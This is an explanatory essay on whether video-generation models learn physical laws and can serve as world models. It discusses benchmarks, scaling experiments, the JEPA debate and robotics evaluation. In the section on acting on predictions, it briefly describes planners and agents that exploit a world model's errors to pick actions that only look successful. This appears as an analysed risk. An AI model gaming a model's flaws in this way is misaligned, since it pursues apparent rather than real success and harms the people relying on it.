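To check the measuring programs, Gao and colleagues ran them on 480 simple animations that they had computed from the correct laws. These averaged 97.53 for physics, so the programs can recognise correct motion when the picture is clean. The evidence is weaker for generated footage, which is messier. In 917 pairs of clips, the programs' choice of the more physically correct clip matched a human annotator's 51.58 percent of the time. The choice of a vision-language model that judged the clips directly matched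 43.40 percent of the time. Two humans agreed only 56.60 percent of the time, so human judgement is an unreliable standard here.

Many everyday events involve several physical laws in a row, as when a ball rolls down a ramp, flies off the end and hits another ball. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of 400 mechanics cases published in July, includes such sequences, and most video models scored lower on them than on cases with a single law. Seedance 2.0, the best video model, scored 0.389 out of 1 on the sequences and between 0.450 and 0.510 on the three groups of single-law cases. Veo 3.1 scored 0.235 on the sequences and between 0.288 and 0.420 on the single-law groups. Sequences are probably harder because errors in position and velocity at the end of one stage carry over into the next. The scores also include marks for reading labels and choosing formulas. On the part that tests only whether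 the generated motion follows the law, Seedance scored 0.315 and Veo 0.160.

### What training on video can teach

Tests of finished models can't settle OpenAI's hypothesis about scaling while so little is known about the models' training data. In November 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own models. They based the design on Sora's and trained the models on simulated videos of coloured balls that moved steadily, collided or fell in an arc. They also varied the size of the network and the number of videos to provide the measurement missing from OpenAI's report.

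When the balls had speeds and sizes within the training range, the models were almost perfect. For steady motion, the largest network in the main comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, while the measuring method itself had an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce the out-of-range error. For a medium-sized network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

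Results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and hit one another. When the training videos covered 6 combinations, people judged 67 percent of the generated clips of unseen combinations physically abnormal. With 60 combinations, that fell to 10 percent. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from quantity.

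Outside the training range, the models' errors seemed to come from imitating the most similar training example. If the training videos showed only fast balls, some moving left and some right, a slow ball might set off correctly and then reverse. If they showed red balls and blue squares, a red square could turn into a ball. Colour seemed to count most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues called this "case-based" generalisation and concluded that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover fundamental physical laws.

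Two years later, a study of swinging lamps reached a more favourable result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, published in November, took six existing video models, including Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano. The task was to show how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling it hangs from. The models received a picture of the lamp and the movement of the ceiling, and had to generate 12 seconds of video. The correct angle θ follows this equation, in which each dot stands for a rate of change over time:

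θ̈ + 2ζω θ̇ + ω² sinθ = −(ü/L) cosθ

Here ü is the ceiling's acceleration, L is the pendulum's effective length, ω is its natural frequency, and ζ (zeta) is the damping, which makes the swing die down.

Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't keep the lamp's shape. This is weak evidence about the released models, since most of them couldn't yet use the added inputs that described the shaking. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 5,206 simulated videos, keeping the ordinary denoising objective and adding no term for physics.

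Afterwards all six reproduced resonance, the large swing that builds up when the ceiling shakes at about the lamp's own frequency. Five also kept the lamp on the circular arc that a rigid rod requires, and made wide swings take longer than narrow ones. This last effect is small. For a widest angle θ₀, measured in radians, the period is:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16)

T₀ is the period of a very small swing. The period grows by about 7 percent as the amplitude increases from 10 degrees to 60. In the training videos, nonlinear effects accounted for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement, so a model could have ignored them with almost no increase in error.

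These five successes came when the models were given two seconds of real swinging. When they were given only a single frame of a lamp held out to one side, only Wan reproduced the longer period, and only in three of four runs with different random seeds. Hunyuan left a lamp released at 60 degrees motionless in mid-air. When it was given two seconds of swinging, it swung the lamp at once, and the period lengthened correctly with the angle.

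Li and colleagues explain this by separating three abilities that a single score mixes together. A model needs the law (how the motion changes from any given moment), the state (for a pendulum, its position and velocity), and propagation (carrying the state forward correctly as the video continues). Hunyuan had learned the law but couldn't work out the state from one picture. A still frame doesn't show velocity, but the lamp was at rest, and a model that handled unfamiliar positions well would have shown it falling.

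The models had a separate problem with propagation. They generated video two seconds at a time, each time continuing from their own last two seconds. Replacing that generated history with true frames removed 61 to 76 percent of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. Most of the later error therefore came from errors in earlier generated frames, as with drift in any long rollout.

### Does the finding of imitation survive?

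The lamp study directly tested whether the models were imitating their training examples. The training lamps had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers also tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the nearest example would have given these lamps a period within the training range. Wan, Hunyuan and a third model, Helios, gave them periods outside that range in every case, and Cosmos3-Nano did so in at least 33 of 36. When the researchers changed or stopped the earthquake halfway through, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 tests, although it had not been trained on such edits.

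So the claim that video models can only imitate cases is too general. Kang and colleagues' measurements still hold for the models they trained, and the lamp study helps to explain them. Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos alone. On familiar cases, these models had about half of Wan's error. But they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, and when a scene had three lamps, they merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. Kang's networks had also started from scratch on a narrow set of videos. Broad earlier training seems to explain why some models can extrapolate beyond their examples while others mostly just fit them.

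The newer result also has limits. The unfamiliar lengths were only 14 to 17 percent from the nearest training examples, and the models learned from thousands of clean videos of a single kind of system. The result shows what models can learn from the training objective with suitable data, but not that they would learn the same thing from general footage or that a bigger model would need less targeted data. It therefore doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' conclusion about scaling alone. The released models that Gao and colleagues tested had broad training without such targeted data, and most of them handled a simple falling ball badly.

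Suitable training data may not be enough for a model to learn collisions. Li and colleagues trained another version of Wan on lamps, double pendulums and a block that rocks and strikes the floor. The block should lose some of its rotational speed at each impact, but in the generated videos it lost only 31 percent of the correct amount, and the figure stayed below half even when the model was given the true history. In Gao and colleagues' exam, videos of a head-on collision between two equal balls scored about 15 on average, roughly what a clip gets for consistency alone. By contrast, most video models scored higher on the collision cases in *Apple-π* than on its gravity cases, but those scores include label reading. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are hard to learn because they are brief, whereas a pendulum's period affects every swing. These brief contacts matter most for robots that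 have to push or grasp things.

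## Whether generating pixels amounts to modelling the world

Failures on falling balls and colliding blocks show that current generators often get physics wrong. They leave open whether a network trained to produce video could come to model the world at all. The case that it could runs as follows:

1. To predict video accurately, a network has to track whatever causes the images.
2. Video generators predict better as they grow.
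3. So large enough generators will come to model those causes.

Suppose a ball moving at 20 pixels a frame rolls behind a box 200 pixels wide. It should start to reappear about ten frames later. A network that has learned only what balls look like could get this timing right only by luck, so one that gets it right reliably must retain some information about the ball's speed while the ball is hidden.

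Video generators are appealing partly because nobody has to write the physics down. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, the computer scientist Vincent Sitzmann says that writing physics simulators by hand is incredibly complicated and realistically doesn't work. He sees video models as the first "glimpse of a universal simulator" that learns from data alone. "Doesn't work" is too strong, since engineers do use hand-written simulators, including the engine behind NVIDIA's Sim-Transfer, but he has a point about crumpled towels, which are hard to simulate by hand.

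### One believable video is not a prediction

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked OpenAI's claim soon after Sora's launch in February 2024. He wrote that a video generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed", in a comment quoted on the blog of the headset maker Vive. Viewers will accept any plausible continuation, so better-looking clips are poor evidence that a generator predicts better.

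I think LeCun's remark is right about audiences but less so about training. Suppose that in footage of cups near the edge of a table, the cup stays put in 70 percent of clips, somebody picks it up in 25 percent, and it falls in 5 percent. A generator that always showed a hand picking up the cup would satisfy viewers. But its training error would be higher than that of a network whose guesses reflected all three frequencies, because training averages the error over all the clips. The remark is therefore a good reason to distrust showcase videos, but a weak reason to distrust tests that measure a falling ball.

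Yann LeCun's other, more fundamental objection is that generating pixels is wasteful. In *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Landymore quotes him as saying that generating pixels is fine if you want videos, but "a losing proposition" if you want to understand how the world works. Text is easier to predict because it has a finite number of symbols. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but a video model can't do this for frames because there are too many to list.

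In lecture slides from Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. LeCun (2026) repeated the argument, citing experiments from 2016 in which networks that predicted pixels produced blurry pictures. To see why the pictures blur, suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing either 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25, so a network trained to minimize this error learns to draw two half-transparent balls.

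Diffusion models mostly avoid this problem, because the random noise they start from leads them to one outcome or the other. LeCun's own slides list them among the ways to sample from a range of predictions. Generating pixels is still wasteful, because the model has to draw every leaf in the background, including its unpredictable fluttering, even if only the ball matters.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder h turns what the camera has seen, o, into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor f then tries to predict the representation of the part it hasn't seen, o′, and training reduces the distance between the two:

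error = ‖ f(h(o)) − h(o′) ‖

If the encoder omits the leaves, the predictor doesn't have to forecast their positions. Sora also works on a compressed representation, but OpenAI trained that representation so that a decoder could reconstruct the full image from it, including the leaves.

### How V-JEPA did against a pixel predictor

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) tests the two approaches with a method borrowed from research on infants. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure which the baby looks at for longer. The researchers showed similar pairs to V-JEPA, Meta's video version of the architecture. They measured its "surprise" as the distance between the representation it predicted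 and the one the encoder computed from the real frames. V-JEPA passed if its surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50 percent.

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70 percent on every IntPhys property.

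This is decent evidence for LeCun's view, but we can't infer much about Sora from it. VideoMAEv2 isn't a diffusion model and isn't used to generate videos. It also differs from V-JEPA in its training data, so the prediction target may not explain the whole gap. Garrido and colleagues say the result doesn't rule out pixel predictors learning intuitive physics.

The result also depends on how the test measures surprise. If a small ball vanishes, perhaps half a percent of the pixels change, and ordinary errors in the texture of the floor can easily outweigh that. A pixel predictor could have correctly predicted that the ball should still be there and fail anyway. This partly supports LeCun's complaint that such detail obscures the signal, but failing the test doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about balls.

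V-JEPA showed no significant advantage over untrained networks in tests of collisions and of whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the model's low frame rate or the rarity of such events in its training videos. The model also processed only three or four seconds of video at a time and took no actions as input. Pixel generators also struggle with impacts, so changing the prediction target hasn't removed the difficulty that matters most for robots.

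### The case for keeping the pixels

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) reply in *Critiques of World Models* that if a model is trained only to predict representations, there may be nothing to stop those representations from becoming uninformative. The easiest way to make a representation predictable is to make it the same for every picture. The error of f is then zero, but the network has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse.

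V-JEPA's developers guard against collapse by computing the targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. That helps, though *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes a phase early in training when the error drops quickly while the representations remain useless for other tasks. A developer who watched only the error would think training was going well. With a pixel predictor, the developer can at least inspect the predicted images.

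Xing and colleagues also have a theorem, which *PAN* (2025), a paper on a world model built to their design, uses against LeCun: good reconstruction implies good prediction of representations, but the reverse doesn't hold. The idea is easy to see in a simplified form. Let ô′ be the predicted frame and o′ the real one, and suppose the encoder never magnifies the difference between two frames by more than a factor K. Then:

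‖ h(ô′) − h(o′) ‖ ≤ K ‖ ô′ − o′ ‖

If the pixels are nearly right, the representation must be nearly right too. The reverse doesn't hold, because an encoder that gives every frame the same representation makes the error in the representation zero however bad the picture is.

I don't think this answers the complaint about waste. The theorem applies to networks that already predict pixels well, and LeCun doubts that a network can do so with reasonable resources. K can also be large, because a useful encoder should react strongly when a small ball vanishes, even though few pixels change. A small pixel error may therefore still hide a serious mistake.

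The lamp study is better evidence against LeCun's view. Most of its generators learned the faint nonlinear effect through ordinary denoising, so a model trained to generate pixels can still learn a weak physical signal. However, a street full of trees is harder to model than a clean simulated lamp.

Xing and colleagues want a world model to simulate "all actionable possibilities", and they exclude generators that give a user no way to compare decisions. They therefore do not defend Sora, but they do defend the training signal. In their design, the model predicts at several levels of abstraction, and a decoder ties the predictions to what a camera would record.

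### Does a simulator need an explicit state?

A physics engine works from a list of objects and their locations, including hidden objects. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Sora has no such list. He calls it at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, rather than how it works.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, state the contrast in symbols. In a classical world model, the next state S depends on the present state and the action A:

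S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)

Most large video generators are "stateless" in the sense that they predict the next observation from past ones, as W does in NVIDIA's formula, and use the history of frames in place of an explicit state. That history is often enough. Given two seconds of motion, for example, Hunyuan made a lamp swing. The lamp's speed can be worked out from those frames, whether or not the network stores it as a labelled variable.

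Past frames are no longer enough when a mug has been behind a box for so long that none of the frames the model retains show it. Retaining more frames helps, but each one requires more memory and computation, whereas an explicit state can stay the same size however long the scene lasts.

Some facts about a scene never appear in the frames. For example, two cardboard boxes can look identical even though one is full of books. A physics engine simulates them correctly only because someone entered their masses. A learned model with an explicit state would have to guess the masses until something pushed the boxes, just as a video generator would. Lacking an explicit state is therefore a handicap for memory, but much less of one for learning how things move.

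*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, makes a broader version of the objection. It describes current models as samplers that have learned which visual patterns tend to follow which, rather than solvers that compute how a physical system evolves. I'm not sure the two are as different as this suggests. Once the lamp's length and starting motion are fixed, nearly all the plausible videos show the same swing, so a sampler that has learned this will give the same answer as a solver.

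The researcher trzhang0116 points out in *World models* that a network that has found real physical regularities and one that has memorised its videos can have identical training errors. A video generator therefore has to be tested outside its training data to see whether its answers still hold.

Another way to tell them apart is to look inside. Researchers run a network on clips in which they know the speed of a ball, record its internal activity z, and train a simple formula called a probe to recover the speed:

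estimated speed = w · z + b

If the probe works on new clips, the network's activity z contains the ball's speed, but the network may not use it when making predictions. To find out, the researchers have to change z so that the probe reads a higher speed, and check whether the network then predicts a faster ball.

French Tech Journal's *Interpreting physics in video world models* presents a 2026 study that it calls one of the first to analyse how a video encoder represents physical variables. The encoder, V-JEPA 2, produces no pixels, so the study's findings don't carry over to Sora or Genie. The evidence for generators is more indirect. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, by the roboticist Anirudha Majumdar (2026), lists the ability to separate objects from their surroundings among the skills that emerge from training on video prediction. A network that can outline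 a mug must represent something about where the mug is, but this is far from showing that it tracks the mug's weight or speed.

### Whether the predictions are good enough to act on

A robotics engineer may not care what is inside the network. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) argues for judging a world model mainly by how much it helps an agent decide and learn, with photorealism secondary. It also warns that a confidently wrong model can be worse than having no model.

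*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's video generator Veo to test robot policies without running them on a robot. Majumdar, who worked on the study, explains that generating pixels helps because most such policies need camera images as input, which a model that predicts only abstract representations can't provide. Researchers can also edit the first image, for instance by adding an unfamiliar object, to see how the policy performs.

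A simulator used to choose between robot policies can be inaccurate and still be useful. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 30 percent of real trials, and in 60, 45 and 20 percent of simulated ones. The simulator underestimates every success rate, but the policy that does best in simulation is also the best in reality. The simulator becomes misleading if its errors favour one policy enough to change the ranking, for example because objects tend to vanish when a gripper moves quickly.

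Majumdar writes that working on Veo changed his mind about whether video models could be useful for robotics. He is not a neutral judge, but he acknowledges that objects duplicate, disappear or change shape, and that one appeared from nowhere in the Veo work. He says good-quality video for robotics is limited to 20 to 30 seconds.

Choosing actions with a world model is riskier than testing a finished policy with it. Suppose a robot tries 100 ways of pushing a mug towards a target inside the model. The model correctly predicts that 99 will fail, but in the last one it wrongly shows the mug sliding through a wall and landing on the target. The robot will choose that push because it has the best predicted result. Any method that searches for the best prediction will also find errors that make an action look better than it is, and a more extensive search will find more of them.

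An agent that learns all its behaviour inside a model has thousands of chances to exploit the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one that way in *World Models*, and they suggested that models trained incrementally to simulate reality might help transfer such skills back to the real world. Incremental training should especially help correct mistakes that make an action look better than it is. For example, a robot tries a push that worked in the model on a real table, the mug hits the wall, and the failure goes into the next round of training data.

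However, more data of the wrong kind won't help. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that a planner needs to predict what would happen if it acted differently, while training teaches a model what did happen next in the recordings. For example, human operators who have already lifted some identical-looking boxes might push the heavy ones hard and the light ones gently, so that every box slides about ten centimetres. A model can fit these recordings perfectly by learning that boxes slide ten centimetres however hard they are pushed. It would then predict the same distance for a robot pushing a light box hard, when the box would actually fly off the table.

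In these recordings, a model can predict perfectly and still have the cause wrong, which is a problem for the premise that accurate prediction requires tracking causes. Predicting representations instead of pixels doesn't fix this. *Do-JEPA* proposes training on pairs of futures that share the same starting state and noise and differ only in the action. Nobody can replay a real scene with the same noise, so I expect most such pairs to come from conventional physics engines.

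Even a good world model may not lead to good decisions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that AI agents with access to a world model hesitated, over-analysed and misread its output. So if a robot does badly with a world model, its planner may be at fault.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is about how to define "world model", which no experiment will settle. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) contrasts a narrow definition, common in reinforcement learning, with a much broader one. Under the narrow definition, a world model is a learned function that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. Sora doesn't meet this definition, however good its physics is, because it doesn't take actions as input. Under the broad definition, a world model is a general-purpose simulator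 that supports reasoning about what would happen under different choices, and systems like Genie and Cosmos are at least candidates.

Marcus's objection can be read as a definition or as a testable claim. If a simulator must by definition keep a list of objects, a stateless generator isn't one, even if its predictions are perfect. If he means that such generators will continue to fail to preserve objects that are out of view, researchers can test this by hiding a mug for ten seconds, then a minute, then an hour, and counting how often it reappears in the right place.

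LeCun's claim about waste can also be tested. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, disagree with him about reconstruction but accept that only tests can settle how much it matters. A fair test would train a pixel model and a JEPA on the same videos and actions with the same computing power, then have a robot plan with each. The tasks should last minutes, because predicting every visual detail ought to harm planning most on long tasks.

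Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years, partly because film-making and social media will pay for their development whatever roboticists do. He would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical part of robots' world models within about five years, probably alongside video generators. His main doubt is whether the features that are easiest to predict are also the ones a robot needs.
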